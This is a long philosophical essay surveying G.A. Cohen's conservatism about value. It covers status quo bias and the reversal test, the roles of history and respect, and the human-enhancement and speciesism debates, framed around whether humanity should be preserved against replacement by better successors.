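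Bader has a more serious worry about treating the bias as extra value. Before the exchange, you stand to lose 13 (the old painting's 10 plus its bias of 3) and gain 12, so you should dread it. Afterwards, the new painting exists and has its own bias of 3, so you have lost 13 and gained 15, and should apparently be glad. Adams's point that gladness after the event doesn't vindicate the decision may help answer this worry. But Bader also thinks that adding value to a thing is the wrong way to show that it matters apart from its value. He suggests that existing things have a status we should respect, rather than extra value to be added to the sum. Cohen seems to have wanted the extra-value reading, because he wanted his view to be compatible with consequentialism.

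Bad things raise a further problem, which Bader says Cohen never addressed. If existing good things deserve a bias in their favour, existing bad things might deserve a bias against them. A hideous monument worth −10 would then count as −13, and replacing it with one worth −12 would look like an improvement. Once built, the new monument would count as −15, so replacing it with one worth −14 would also look like an improvement, and a series of such replacements would make things steadily worse. Cohen's best answer is probably that we may owe good things loyalty because they already exist without owing bad things extra hostility for the same reason.

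"Existing" also covers some future things. Cohen accepted that we can respect or abuse future things now, and Bader takes the bias to cover whatever will exist regardless of what we choose. That excludes a child nobody has yet decided to have, so Cohen's reason against the childless route has to come from something that already exists, such as humanity itself or a particular community.

Cohen's bias did not extend to injustice, and he opposed political Conservatism because he thought it conserved unjust arrangements. Chappell reported that at a 2008 workshop on the draft, one participant said we may now be glad the pyramids exist, although nobody should have tolerated the slave labour that built them. Chappell recalled that Cohen limited such gladness to things of personal value, as when parents are glad of the history that led to their own children. As Chappell recalled it, Cohen's view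 was that we should cherish everything else of value that exists, but not think it would have been a pity if history had produced something better in the first place.

All Souls is an awkward example for someone with this view. A commenter on Brighouse's post remarked that the independence Cohen praised depended on the college's investments, as one of Cohen's footnotes acknowledged, and that one might expect a Marxist to say more about that. More broadly, McPherson argues that accepting the given is hard to combine with Cohen's belief that justice requires us to remove the effects of sheer luck on who gets what, since talents and family circumstances are given too. Cohen himself applied his conservatism only where justice was not at stake.

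Cohen also declined to say how much weight the conservative reason has. In the draft that Brighouse quotes, he says that philosophers like him care more about a cake's ingredients than about their proportions. Brighouse replies that how much one value matters relative to another is a philosophical question, and one people must answer before they can act. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, commenting on the post, partly defended Cohen, saying that philosophers do compare values in general terms but may be no better than anyone else at comparing them exactly.

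The omission leaves Cohen without a test for hard cases. Sass imagines a beautiful historic building that is a fire hazard and very expensive to repair. A consequentialist can at least say that the total value of each option would settle the matter. Cohen can say only that there is a reason to keep the building, and that it might or might not be enough. He could say the same about humanity in the standard case, where successors would bring a gain of 20 units.

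### One friendship and one community

Ruth and Daniel are friends who have played chess together every Thursday for twenty years. Their employer is thinking of moving Daniel abroad. If he moved, he and Ruth would each form a new friendship somewhat better than their current one, even after accounting for the distress of parting.

Personal value gives Ruth and Daniel, but not their employer, a reason to refuse, because the friendship is theirs. The employer may have to take their wishes into account, but only out of consideration for them as employees. Particular value gives the employer a different kind of reason. If the friendship is good in its own right, anyone who could end it has some reason not to, including people who have never met Ruth or Daniel.

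The two grounds are hard for the friends themselves to distinguish. If Ruth and Daniel stopped caring about each other, their friendship would lose its personal value, but there would hardly be a friendship left for particular value to protect. The grounds are easier to distinguish when a friendship isn't very good. Two people may be deeply attached to a friendship that consists mostly of malicious gossip. Its personal value may give them a reason to keep it, while its particular value gives outsiders little or no reason to preserve it. Neither ground would have helped Ruth decide whom to befriend when she first moved to town. She could have chosen someone better than Daniel without wronging any existing friendship.

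The difference is easier to see with a community, because a community can outlast its members' attachment to it. Suppose the government proposes to close a fishing village of 400 people, which has its own dialect and a volunteer lifeboat crew, and move everyone to a new town. Community life is worth 100 in the village and would be worth 110 in the town, after allowing for grief and disruption. Residents who love the village have a reason of personal value to keep it, and so do some people who emigrated years ago. A teenager who can't wait to leave has no such reason, and neither does the minister responsible, who has never been there.

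Particular value gives the minister and the teenager a reason to preserve the village too. That reason would remain even if all 400 residents gladly took the offer, but it is hard to believe that it should often outweigh their wishes. It is mainly useful against planners who consider only the ten-unit gain. Personal value would provide a stronger reason to preserve the village, but only while people love it.

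Neither ground requires the village to keep the same inhabitants, since villages survive births and deaths. How much else may change is less clear. All Souls would have survived taking the outside money, but Cohen still thought something worth keeping was at risk. A village that slowly lost its dialect and its lifeboat might raise the same worry, even though nobody had closed it. But if the government can build the new town and leave the village alone, Cohen's conservatism gives no reason to object, however much better the new town is.

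## Attempts to explain the conservative judgment away, 2006 to 2021

Cohen relied on examples such as the statue and the college, where most readers feel some reluctance to make the exchange. Critics can explain that reluctance without accepting his thesis. It may be a bias toward whatever already exists, or a sound response to something the total view could also take into account, such as the separate importance of each person or the history of an old building.

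### Mugs, chocolate and electricity

*The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (1989), by the economist Jack Knetsch, reports a well-known experiment on people's reluctance to exchange what they have. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord describe it in *The Reversal Test* (2006). As payment for filling out a short questionnaire, one group of students received decorated mugs and the other received large Swiss chocolate bars. Everyone could then swap by raising a card with the word "Trade" on it, but about 90 per cent kept what they had.

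If the students had chosen the gift they liked better, about half should have traded. Suppose 60 per cent of students prefer mugs. Because the gifts were assigned at random, about 40 per cent of the mug group and 60 per cent of the chocolate group would have the gift they liked less. With groups of equal size, the average is half, whatever share of students prefer mugs.

Status quo bias is a preference for the present state of affairs merely because it is the present state. The mug experiment is not a clear case of it because, as Bostrom and Ord point out, the students may have become attached to their gifts, and such attachment need not be irrational. They think attachment is less likely to explain the results of a survey of electricity customers in California. One group of customers had a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers asked each customer to choose among six combinations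 of reliability and price, one of which was their current service. Among those with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among those with the unreliable supply, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one. Few of the second group can have been attached to an unreliable supply, though some may have adapted to it.

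*Against Conservatism About Value* repeats the charge against Cohen that people who cling to a mug or a poor electricity supply would probably cling to a statue or a species too, whether or not they had any reason to.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to detect status quo bias in moral arguments. Their main example is the claim that safely raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. They ask people who believe this whether lowering intelligence would be good. Most would say no. They must then think the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. If intelligence could take many values and only a few of them are local optima, it would be surprising if the actual level were one of them. The reversal test puts the burden of proof on anyone who opposes both changes. If they can't explain why the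 present level is a local optimum, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Opponents of change can sometimes meet this burden. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would require new clothes, vehicles and buildings. Evolution has probably brought the human heart close to its best size relative to the body. Bostrom and Ord don't think such explanations work for intelligence.

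To apply the test to the standard case, let the parameter be the value of the future, which is 100 with humanity and 120 with the successors. The conservative sees a reason against replacing humanity with these successors, and also opposes replacing it with inferior ones whose future would be worth only 80. The conservative accepts that 120 is better than 100, but objects to both changes because they would end humanity. Someone who instead thought that both changes would lower the value of the future would have to explain why 100 happens to be the peak.

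The conservative would also welcome a change that raised the value of human life to 120 and kept humanity in existence. So the conservative doesn't treat the present amount of value as ideal, and the reversal test gives no reason to think otherwise.

However, passing the test doesn't show that the conservative is unbiased. Someone who irrationally favoured whatever exists would also reject both kinds of successor, and could give the same explanation. The test works best when a single quantity goes up or down, and replacing one thing with another is not that kind of change. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they miss one way of meeting the burden of proof.

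### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord also devised a stronger test. Imagine that a chemical has entered the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. Most people would accept the therapy. Many years later the chemical is about to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than people were before the accident. Hardly anyone would say that people should poison the water again to keep intelligence at its current level. But if the higher level is good when it comes about in this way, it is hard to see why its consequences would be bad if people reached it directly. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for using the therapy even if no chemical ever enters the water.

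Suppose, similarly, that a lasting crop blight will reduce the value of continued human life from 100 to 80. Humanity's successors would cope better, and their future would be worth 100 during the blight and 120 if it ended. Replacing humanity would therefore keep the value of the future at 100. Should people do it?

Bostrom and Ord's argument works only if the answer is yes, as it is for the therapy. But the proposed replacement gains 20 units by ending humanity, exactly as in the standard case, so anyone who objects to that case will object to this one too. The test therefore depends on an answer to the question it was supposed to settle. Suppose people went ahead anyway and the blight later ended. The conservative would agree that nobody should then destroy the successors to bring back human beings, since the successors would by then be existing valuable things. But that doesn't show that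 the original replacement was right.

The double reversal test works much better if the people survive. Suppose a treatment makes existing people hardier, so that the value of their future stays at 100 during the blight and rises to 120 afterwards. A conservative could gladly accept the treatment and refuse to reverse it. The test can therefore support improving human life without supporting its replacement.

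Bostrom and Ord note that "the status quo" may mean either the present level of something or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. This suggests another way to check for bias. If birth rates fell so far that successors would replace humanity unless people acted to prevent it, replacement would be the default. Conservatism would still give the same reason to keep humanity, because humanity would still exist. If someone's objection to replacement would fade in that case, it probably comes from attachment to the default.

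### When favouring what exists is rational

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defends some of the preferences that economists regard as biased. He uses "status quo bias" broadly, for any tendency to prefer an outcome because it is the status quo, even when other considerations play a part. He doesn't assume the tendency is irrational.

Nebel also doesn't claim that being the status quo is itself a reason to keep something. Suppose a genie offers to switch Britain to driving on the right, at no cost and with no accidents. Many people would say that Britain's current practice of driving on the left is not in itself a reason to refuse. Nebel thinks existing valuable things are different. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten children and twice as many animals as before. Nebel thinks Job had reason to want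 the first family preserved and to regret its replacement.

If Cohen's thesis is true, people who oppose a change in either direction may have a good explanation. Both raising and lowering human intelligence might damage valuable existing ways of life. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons for raising intelligence may still be stronger.

A conservative's preferences may also look inconsistent. While humanity exists, the conservative prefers keeping humanity. If the successors existed instead, the conservative would prefer keeping them. Nebel answers with a model from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which preferences depend on a starting point. Let H stand for humanity and S for the successors, and let the small letter show which of them already exists:

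H ≻ₕ S and S ≻ₛ H

The two preferences don't contradict each other, because the conservative never holds both at once. If Cohen is right, the change of preference is also justified, since there is something different to preserve in each case.

Cohen had tried a quicker reply to the charge of bias. Bostrom and Ord say their paper concerns judgments about consequences, and Cohen said his view was about how we should treat valuable things. Nebel thinks this reply fails, because acting as we have reason to act may itself make an outcome better. Suppose two strangers are drowning, and you can save them only by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. One fewer person dies if you take it, but Nebel finds it plausible that the outcome is still better overall if you leave it with her, because you act rightly. Similarly, an outcome might be better because people preserve valuable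 things in it. This wouldn't help the conservative in the standard case, however, because the figure of 100 already includes everything of value in the human future.

Nebel shows that favouring existing things can be rational if there is a reason to preserve them, but he acknowledges that he offers no new argument that there is such a reason. Cohen's main evidence was our judgments about examples, and the studies of mugs and electricity suggest that we would be inclined to make similar judgments even if his thesis were false. So the charge of bias survives in one form. The judgments may be correct, but they are weaker evidence for conservatism than they would be without the bias.

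Conservative judgments are probably still some evidence for conservatism, because our regrets are selective. Sass imagines a company that demolishes an office to build one with slightly better lighting and more space. An executive who grieved over the old office would seem odd, even if it had been extremely productive. Sass also imagines a painter who paints over a good picture to make a great one. An art lover who cried over the good picture wouldn't seem odd. A bias in favour of whatever exists doesn't by itself explain this difference. A defender of the bias explanation could reply that we grow more attached to paintings than to offices, but Sass thinks that even someone who knows little about art could reasonably be moved.

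The bias could also lead conservatives to the wrong decision even if they are right that there is a reason to keep humanity. Nebel warns that it may lead us to give the conservative principle too much weight, and to use the principle as a rationalisation. Suppose the reason to keep humanity is worth 15 units, but bias makes it seem worth 25. In the standard case, we would then turn down a gain of 20 that we should have accepted.

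### Separate people and regret

According to the other challenge, something about Cohen's exchanges is regrettable, but we don't need a conservative principle to explain it. Chappell, in *Value Receptacles* (2015), turns the idea of a separate desire for each person's well-being into a theory of value. He distinguishes two forms of utilitarianism. On the token-monistic form, only total welfare is good for its own sake, and each person's welfare matters as a part of that total. On the token-pluralistic form, each person's welfare is a separate good. Your welfare and Sally's are goods of the same kind and can weigh equally, but neither is just a means to a larger total.

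Both forms can use the same sum to decide what to do, but they support different attitudes. If you can have an equally pleasant massage on your left foot or your right, you will probably be indifferent, because you care about the pleasure and either foot will provide it. But if you can save only one of two people, Chappell thinks you should feel torn.

The same distinction explains regret. If you invest $5 and get back $10, you have no reason to mourn the $5. But if you harm one person slightly to help another a great deal, the harm is still regrettable for the sake of the person who suffers it, even if the benefit outweighs it.

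Chappell also allows utilitarians to revise their account of what is bad. Death, for instance, might be bad both because it prevents future happiness and because it thwarts a person's plans. This could make it wrong to let someone die in the prime of life so that a slightly happier person could take their place. The utilitarian would reach this verdict by counting the thwarted plans as a loss in the total, without giving special weight to what exists.

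Cohen's readers tend to judge that destroying the statue would be regrettable and that we should keep it when the replacement is only somewhat better. Token-pluralism, which counts each artwork as a separate good, as we count each person's welfare, explains the regret. It doesn't explain why we should refuse the exchange, since a token-pluralist who adds up the separate goods will still make it. Readers who are confident only that the loss is regrettable therefore don't need conservatism, but those who are also confident that the exchange would be wrong need a theory other than token-pluralism.

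If humanity is replaced because people stop having children, even the regret is harder to explain, because the human beings who miss out never exist. Chappell doubts that we can want something for the sake of a person who never exists. But he thinks we can want Bill to have a happy child, and separately want Max to have one, perhaps for the sake of the world. If only Bill has a child, we can regret the absence of Max's. A token-pluralist could likewise regret the absence of the human children whom the last generation never has. But if humanity were kept, the successors would never exist, and the token-pluralist could regret that too. Since there could be regret either way, the larger total still favours replacement.

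Humanity as a whole also has no welfare apart from that of its members. Someone who would regret the end of humanity itself, even if every human life had gone well, must appeal to something Chappell's theory of welfare leaves out.

Chappell says in a footnote that respecting people as separate individuals doesn't require us to prefer benefiting actual people to creating new, happier ones, but that there might be other grounds for this preference. If so, utilitarians might wish to change their theory of value. That change would be a step towards conservatism about persons.

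### What history adds

People often explain why an old thing matters by talking about its past. Cohen carried the same eraser throughout his academic career and said he would hate to lose it, even if he could replace it with one of exactly the same shape and dingy colour. He wanted the eraser that had that history. Perhaps many judgments that seem conservative are also about history. Someone who holds the total view could then count a thing's history as part of its value, and would need no further reason to keep it.

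In *Engaging with the Past*, Matthes (2013) agrees that history matters but questions whether it makes things irreplaceable. He calls an object irreplaceable, in a meaningful sense, if no plausible substitute would be valuable in the same way. Having a unique history isn't enough, since everything has one. If a thief takes your umbrella, a new umbrella is exactly what you want, even though the old one had a unique history.

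Matthes raises a related objection to Cohen's idea of particular value. Two umbrellas are distinct from each other, just as two statues are. If being a distinct bearer of value explains why we shouldn't exchange one statue for another, Cohen has to explain why the same isn't true of umbrellas. He can reply that umbrellas are valuable only as means, but then distinctness isn't what explains why we shouldn't exchange the statues.

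Matthes thinks historically significant things are worth valuing because they connect us with the past. Two letters that the same person wrote on the same evening might connect us equally well with the writer, so either could replace the other, but burning one could still be very bad. Matthes makes this point with two Andy Warhol prints from the same series. If they are valuable in exactly the same way, neither is irreplaceable, but throwing one on a bonfire may still be a serious loss.

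Matthes also argues that we have reason to preserve valuable things because people can engage with them, for example by looking at a painting or playing a sport. He thinks there would be no reason to preserve even the *Mona Lisa* if nobody could ever engage with it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to defend humanity by appealing to its history. If the successors could appreciate human paintings and letters, they could look after them without us, so the reason to preserve these works wouldn't be a reason to preserve the people who made them.

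### More reason to keep, without more value

Sass thinks that a thing's history can do more than add to its value. He compared an old building with an equally valuable new one, and suggested that a reason to preserve can be stronger than a reason to create. A simple consequentialist view rules this out, because it holds that the strength of a reason always matches the amount of value at stake.

Sass illustrates the pattern with numbers. Suppose x is an old thing that exists and y is its possible replacement. The reason to preserve x has a strength of 98, but if x didn't exist, the reason to create it would have a strength of only 90. The reason to create y has a strength of 95. If a thing's value corresponds to the strength of the reason to create it, y is more valuable than x by 5 units. If value corresponds to the average of the reasons to create and to preserve, and both are 95 for y,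 then x has a value of 94 and y is more valuable by 1. Either way, we should keep x, because the reason to preserve it (98) is stronger than the reason to create y (95).

A consequentialist could say that a thing's value corresponds only to the reason to preserve it, which would make x more valuable after all. Sass replies that consequentialists usually think of value as something to bring about, so it would be strange for them to ignore reasons to create.

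The numbers show only that such a pattern is possible. To show that it occurs, Sass describes a town that could demolish its cathedral and build a theme park. The children have little to do and the park would bring in money, but many people would still keep the cathedral. A second town has no cathedral and must choose between building one and building the park. Sass stipulates that the new cathedral would acquire the same kind of historical significance as the old one, and that planning delays would keep the park closed for as long as that would take. It still seems reasonable to keep the cathedral in the first town and build the park in the second.

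The consequentialist might answer that existing adds value to a cathedral. Sass finds this odd, since philosophers don't usually treat existence as a property and we don't think it adds value to a theme park or a cinema. He prefers to explain the difference in terms of respect. Tearing down a war memorial to build a theme park would disrespect the dead and the heritage they belong to, but building the park on empty land, with a smaller memorial elsewhere, need not disrespect anyone. A town can't show respect for its heritage just by building as many potentially historic things as possible.

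If the same pattern held for humanity, it would answer a common objection to conservatism. Someone choosing what to put on an empty planet might have more reason to create the successors than to create humanity, but it wouldn't follow that people on an inhabited planet should replace humanity with them. Sass limits his thesis, however, to things that connect us with a cultural and historical heritage. Successors who looked after the cathedrals and honoured the memorials might show that heritage all the respect it deserves, so his argument gives a stronger reason to preserve what human beings have made than to preserve human beings.

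### Mirrored Histories

In *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), David O'Brien accepts part of the consequentialist's complaint. He reconstructs Cohen's thesis and argues that our judgments about Cohen's cases don't favour it over standard views about value that have no conservative element. But he thinks that if you share Cohen's conservative attitude, your judgments about a different case, which he calls Mirrored Histories, do favour the thesis over a wide range of rival views.

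A simple example, not taken from O'Brien, shows why mirrored cases are useful. A sculptor has one block of bronze and can cast it as statue A or statue B. In one history, A has stood for a century, and the town must decide whether to keep it for another century or melt it down and make B. In the mirror image, B has stood for a century, and the town could replace it with A. Let a and b be the value that each statue adds per century. The totals over two centuries are:

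| Statue already standing | Keep it | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2a | a + b |
| B | 2b | a + b |

Keeping A produces the larger total only if a is greater than b, and keeping B does so only if b is greater than a. So someone who thinks the town should keep its statue in both histories can't be relying on a hidden belief that one of the statues is better. The pair of histories rules out an explanation that the consequentialist can offer for almost any single case, including the *David* and All Souls.

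It doesn't rule out every explanation. Suppose any statue is worth 2 units more in its second century, because people have grown up with it and it has acquired a past. Keeping A then gives 2a + 2, and keeping B gives 2b + 2. As long as a and b differ by less than 2, keeping the existing statue gives the larger total in both histories. A consequentialist who counts age or history can therefore agree with the conservative about the statues. To separate the two views, we would have to include the extra value in the totals, as Sass did with the two buildings.

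O'Brien himself thinks that Mirrored Histories suggests a different explanation of apparently conservative judgments, one that deserves consideration in its own right. The support he offers Cohen also depends on readers already having a conservative attitude. Someone who would happily melt down either statue for a slightly better one gets no reason from the case to change their mind.

### Is a shared history enough?

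Relationships might seem the best example of things whose history makes them irreplaceable. If Daniel's employer moved him abroad and a perfect copy of him arrived for Thursday's chess, Ruth would be playing someone with the same jokes and the same weakness in the endgame, but not the person she had played for twenty years. Matthes gives this as part of the reason love doesn't transfer to a clone.

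That explains why the copy is no substitute for Daniel, but not yet why the friendship should continue. Nothing the employer does can change the twenty years that have already happened. If only a connection with the past mattered, Ruth might keep it with a box of old score sheets. But she stands to lose next Thursday's game with Daniel, and the reason to protect that must have something to do with Daniel and the friendship as they are now.

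A long history also isn't always worth continuing. A feud between two families may have lasted a century and become an important part of their valley's history, but nobody has reason to keep it going. And some relationships matter a great deal before they have much history. Parents who have known their baby for three days have every reason to refuse to exchange it for a healthier or happier one.

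Sass sets cases of love aside because they usually involve reasons that only particular people have. Ruth has reasons to keep her friendship with Daniel that a stranger doesn't have, while everyone may have some reason to keep a cathedral. Few friendships have the public significance that Sass's argument requires. Even if history did protect every friendship from interference, it would do little against the childless route, because the last generation's friendships could all last as long as the people in them.

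## Humanity as the thing to be conserved: the enhancement debate, 2013 to 2016

Cohen extended his view from statues and colleges to human beings in only a few lines. He asked whether he would want a genetic manipulation to eliminate envy, and answered that he "would not want to eliminate all of our bad features". He conjectured that our faults are part of the package that makes human beings the particular valuable creatures we cherish. He gave two reasons for preserving human beings: they "exhibit a certain form of value", and "they are us". These reasons match his notions of particular and personal value.

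These remarks bear on the debate about human enhancement, which is the use of drugs, genetic changes or other technology to improve people beyond what health requires. Opponents of enhancement, whom philosophers call bioconservatives, often hold that human nature has value in itself, but they have had trouble explaining why features that evolution happened to produce should have such value. In their 2013 paper on Cohen, Pugh and colleagues pointed out that his view avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require showing that our nature is better than the alternatives. If evolution had given us a different nature, that would be the one to preserve.

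### Two arguments from Cohen's remark

Pugh and colleagues developed an argument from each of Cohen's reasons. In the argument from particular value, human nature is like Michelangelo's *David*, and enhancement would disregard the worth of what already exists even if it made human beings more valuable. Strictly speaking, though, what exists is many particular humans. As with the childless route, the argument applies to children not yet conceived only if humanity is itself an existing thing.

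The argument from personal value can be read individually or collectively. On the individual reading, people may be attached to their own features, including their faults, which gives a government some reason not to improve them by force. But few defenders of enhancement want to force it on anyone, and this reading doesn't cover people who dislike their own features, or embryos, which have no attachments. On the collective reading, human beings developed their nature over a long shared history, and that history gives their nature personal value for all of them. Someone eager to rid the species of envy might then be overlooking a reason to preserve it, much as some members of a community fail to see why its past matters.

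### Why Cohen's view allows so much enhancement

Pugh and colleagues conclude that neither argument supports a sweeping objection, partly because other values can outweigh the conservative bias. Cohen held that justice always does, so his egalitarian view of luck may call for enhancing the less gifted. The survival of the species might also outweigh the bias. Savulescu and the philosopher Ingmar Persson argue that small groups are increasingly able to destroy humanity, and that people may need moral enhancement, such as drugs that strengthen altruism, to prevent this.

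Other enhancements preserve existing value. Pugh and colleagues imagine Edward, whose father died at 72 regretting all he had not done. Edward takes drugs that add thirty years to his life and stop him ageing, so he keeps the memory, hearing and strength he would otherwise lose. A conservative could answer that the present human lifespan also exists and deserves protection. But then each past increase in life expectancy was slightly regrettable too, and Pugh and colleagues think that regret would have been no reason to oppose the measures that lengthened life.

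In another of their examples, Charles's pathological envy is straining his marriage to Charlotte. Therapy has failed, so he takes a drug that reduces envy. He gives up a trait that Cohen wanted the species to keep for the sake of his marriage, which is the kind of thing Cohen most wanted to protect.

A change may go beyond preservation and still respect what exists. Cohen wanted All Souls to keep its identity, but he didn't want it to stay exactly the same. Plumbing and electricity improved the college without threatening that identity, whereas a glass tower in the main quad would threaten it, even if built slowly. Pugh and colleagues use the word "organic" for changes that keep enough continuity of form and function to preserve our sense of a shared heritage. They concede that the term is hard to define, and it is hard to reconcile with one of Cohen's own examples. He imagined a man replacing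 his flesh, piece by piece, with perfect artificial parts, and called this a "ghastly scenario" even though the change was gradual.

Pugh and colleagues also consider whether wanting to improve humanity is disloyal. They answer that love rules out exchanging a spouse for a better one, but it doesn't rule out hoping that the spouse will change. Parents can accept a child completely and still try to improve the child.

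Like the treatment in the crop-blight example, enhancement improves people without replacing them, so a conservative can accept everything in the 2013 paper and still object to replacement. Such a conservative may not welcome one consequence that Pugh and colleagues note, which is that Cohen's view appears to favour extending existing lives over creating new generations. If everyone in one generation took Edward's drugs and had no children, they would conserve existing people very well, but the species would still end with them.

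### Machines, pod people and the goods of human life

In *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that conservatives should make enhancement a priority. He thinks artificial intelligence and robotics threaten three goods central to present life: paid work, government that citizens can understand and take part in, and personal achievement. Suppose a hospital replaces its surgeons with more precise robots. Patients may do better, but a surgeon loses the skill she has built her life around. If the hospital had instead invested in drugs that steady surgeons' hands and reduce fatigue, patients might have benefited and she could have kept her work.

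An obvious objection is that conservatives should resist both the robots and the drugs. Danaher agrees that this would probably be ideal but doubts that it is feasible, because capitalist incentives drive automation. However, he argues for protecting certain goods in human life, not human nature itself. People who enhanced themselves every time the machines improved might still have human surgeons but lose most of what Cohen called the package.

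The philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes radical enhancement because it could cut people off from what they now value. In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies discusses Agar's example from the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace humans with contented, emotionless "pod people". Agar thinks a human would be wrong to become one, even knowing that they would be glad of it afterwards. He explains this by appealing to values that are relative to our species.

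Davies thinks people's reason to resist being changed depends on how much the threatened values matter to them, rather than on their being human. A young radical who fears turning into a ruthless capitalist like her father may have the same kind of reason to resist, even though she would still be human. Davies finds the conservative bias most resilient in close relationships. If he is right, our horror at the pod people has more to do with our partners and commitments than with humanity, and anyone who wants to conserve the species still needs a reason that concerns the species.

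### Williams's human prejudice

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that being human was such a reason. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains and defends the argument of Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice". Williams denied that anything matters from the point of view of the universe, from which language and culture rank no higher than the capacities of insects. But human beings matter to one another, and Williams thought ethics had to start from the human standpoint. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking what else is true of them.

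Williams also imagined aliens, wiser and better than we are, who conclude that the universe would be better off without our prejudices, or without us. He doubted that people who value only traits such as rationality could justify resisting. Everyone else could appeal to loyalty to their species, as members of a threatened culture appeal to loyalty to it. Peter Singer replied that if a fair and well-informed judge found that removing our species was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should reject the tribal instinct and say "I'm on the side that does what is right".

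A racist could describe racial loyalty in Williams's terms, so Williams tried to explain how favouring humans differs from racism. He argued that racists usually either discriminate without giving reasons or offer bad ones, such as false claims about intelligence, while people who favour humans treat "it's a human being" as a reason that needs no support. In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016), Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu reply that this difference is an accident of history, since a racist could treat "he's white" in the same way. They also suggest why the human prejudice has gone so long without a defence. As far as we know, only human beings can understand the claim that being human matters, and the claim favours all of them. Nobody it disfavours has ever been able to ask for a justification, though successors would be able to.

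Grau answers that Williams was describing how these prejudices actually work, and that Williams himself allowed that the human prejudice might still be a prejudice despite the difference. This seems a fair reading, but it weakens the argument, because Williams has then shown how deep loyalty to humanity goes in most people without giving anyone who lacks it a reason to adopt it.

Pugh and colleagues also change the story of the fire. If we heard that the human beings in the building were permanently unconscious, it would be much less plausible that we would send every resource we have. They conclude that in the original story we were assuming that the people inside were persons, meaning beings with capacities such as autonomy and self-consciousness over time. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, add a benevolent extraterrestrial who has all these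 capacities. They think that if you could save either the alien or a permanently unconscious human in another room, but not both, you ought to save the alien.

Grau thinks our practices show that we don't value human beings only for such capacities. For example, as the philosopher Cora Diamond observed, we don't eat our dead. Pugh and colleagues could accept this. They allow that being human may count for something where personhood is absent, but claim that personhood counts for vastly more.

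### Hurka's two bases for partiality

If being human isn't a reason on its own, loyalty to humanity needs another basis. Pugh and colleagues look for one in partiality, the extra weight we give to those with whom we have a special relation. Suppose your brother is drowning on one side of a pier and two strangers on the other, and you can't reach both sides. Most people think you may save your brother. But sharing a race with one person wouldn't excuse saving him instead of two others. An account of partiality has to explain why being someone's brother can justify this preference when being of the same race can't.

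In *The justification of national partiality* (1997), the philosopher Thomas Hurka asked whether favouring one's own nation is more like favouring one's family or one's race. According to Pugh and colleagues, he answered that justified partiality rests on both the history people share and the good they have produced together. A former SS soldier shares a history with his old comrades, but that history is evil, so it doesn't justify favouring them. Good qualities aren't enough either, since a clone of your wife, like the copy of Daniel, would have no history with you.

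Most citizens of a country never meet, so their shared history involves little interaction. But they may have produced a great deal of good together, such as a national health service, and Hurka thinks that can be enough to give them reasons to favour one another. These reasons are weaker than those between people who have produced comparable goods and also know one another.

Pugh and colleagues apply both bases to the species. Human beings share a history in which they developed and used the capacities that make them persons. Chimpanzees share an earlier part of our biological history and dogs share part of our cultural history, but neither took part in that development. Humans have also produced science, art and a great deal of welfare. They have done much evil too, and the argument depends on the good outweighing it, as Pugh and colleagues believe it does. Otherwise, human beings would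 be in the position of the SS soldier.

This argument develops only one of Cohen's two reasons, "they are us". On this argument, only humans have a reason to favour humanity, whereas particular value was supposed to give anyone, even an alien or a successor, a reason to do so. But Pugh and colleagues avoid Cohen's more disputed claims about value, since almost everyone already accepts partiality to friends and family.

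### The charge of speciesism

Singer calls bias towards members of one's own species "speciesism", and he regards it as a prejudice like racism and sexism. Savulescu had earlier accused Williams of speciesism. He argued that belonging to a species means being able to interbreed or having a certain chromosomal structure, and that neither has moral significance.

Grau replies that the biologist's concept of a human is the wrong one. Savulescu imagines that we discover half the population has silicon-based bodies. We would hardly mind, and he infers that species doesn't matter to us. Grau infers instead that the silicon people would still be human in the everyday sense, which is older than any theory of genes. This answers Savulescu well, but it may not help someone who wants to resist replacement. If silicon people can be human in the sense that matters, then successors who fall in love and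 write novels might be human too, and humanity would not clearly end if they took over.

Pugh and colleagues reply differently. They grant that species membership has no significance in itself, and defend partiality only so far as human beings stand in a valuable relation to one another. They say race and sex involve no such relation. But many ethnic groups share a long history and have produced music, literature and political movements together, so Hurka's two bases for partiality seem to allow them some as well. Williams accepted the parallel with ethnic loyalty, while acknowledging the lies and violence that often go with such loyalty.

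The reply is more convincing when combined with a limit that Pugh and colleagues take from McMahan. McMahan argued that special relations among humans, if they count at all, justify doing only "marginally more" for humans and don't lower the standard of treatment we owe to everyone else. Much of what is wrong with racism is that people are treated worse than that standard allows. Someone who meets every duty to aliens, but saves a human rather than an alien when only one can be saved, has not treated the alien this way.

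Pugh and colleagues defend partiality towards humanity only tentatively in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*. They acknowledge that Samuel Scheffler and John Cottingham, two philosophers who have tried to explain when partiality is justified, both doubt that partiality towards humanity is justified. Pugh and colleagues accept that if it isn't, even their weak objection to enhancement may rest on a bias as bad as racism.

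### Saving humanity instead of a better civilisation

Suppose now that the fire threatens a human person and an alien person. Pugh and colleagues find it plausible that you may save the human. Both have the same claim as persons, so partiality can break the tie. They describe reasons of partiality as "lexically inferior" to reasons that come from the value of persons, which means that partiality counts only when those other reasons are equally balanced. Such a tie-breaker would favour humanity if humans and successors had equal claims, but it could not outweigh even a slightly stronger claim from the successors.

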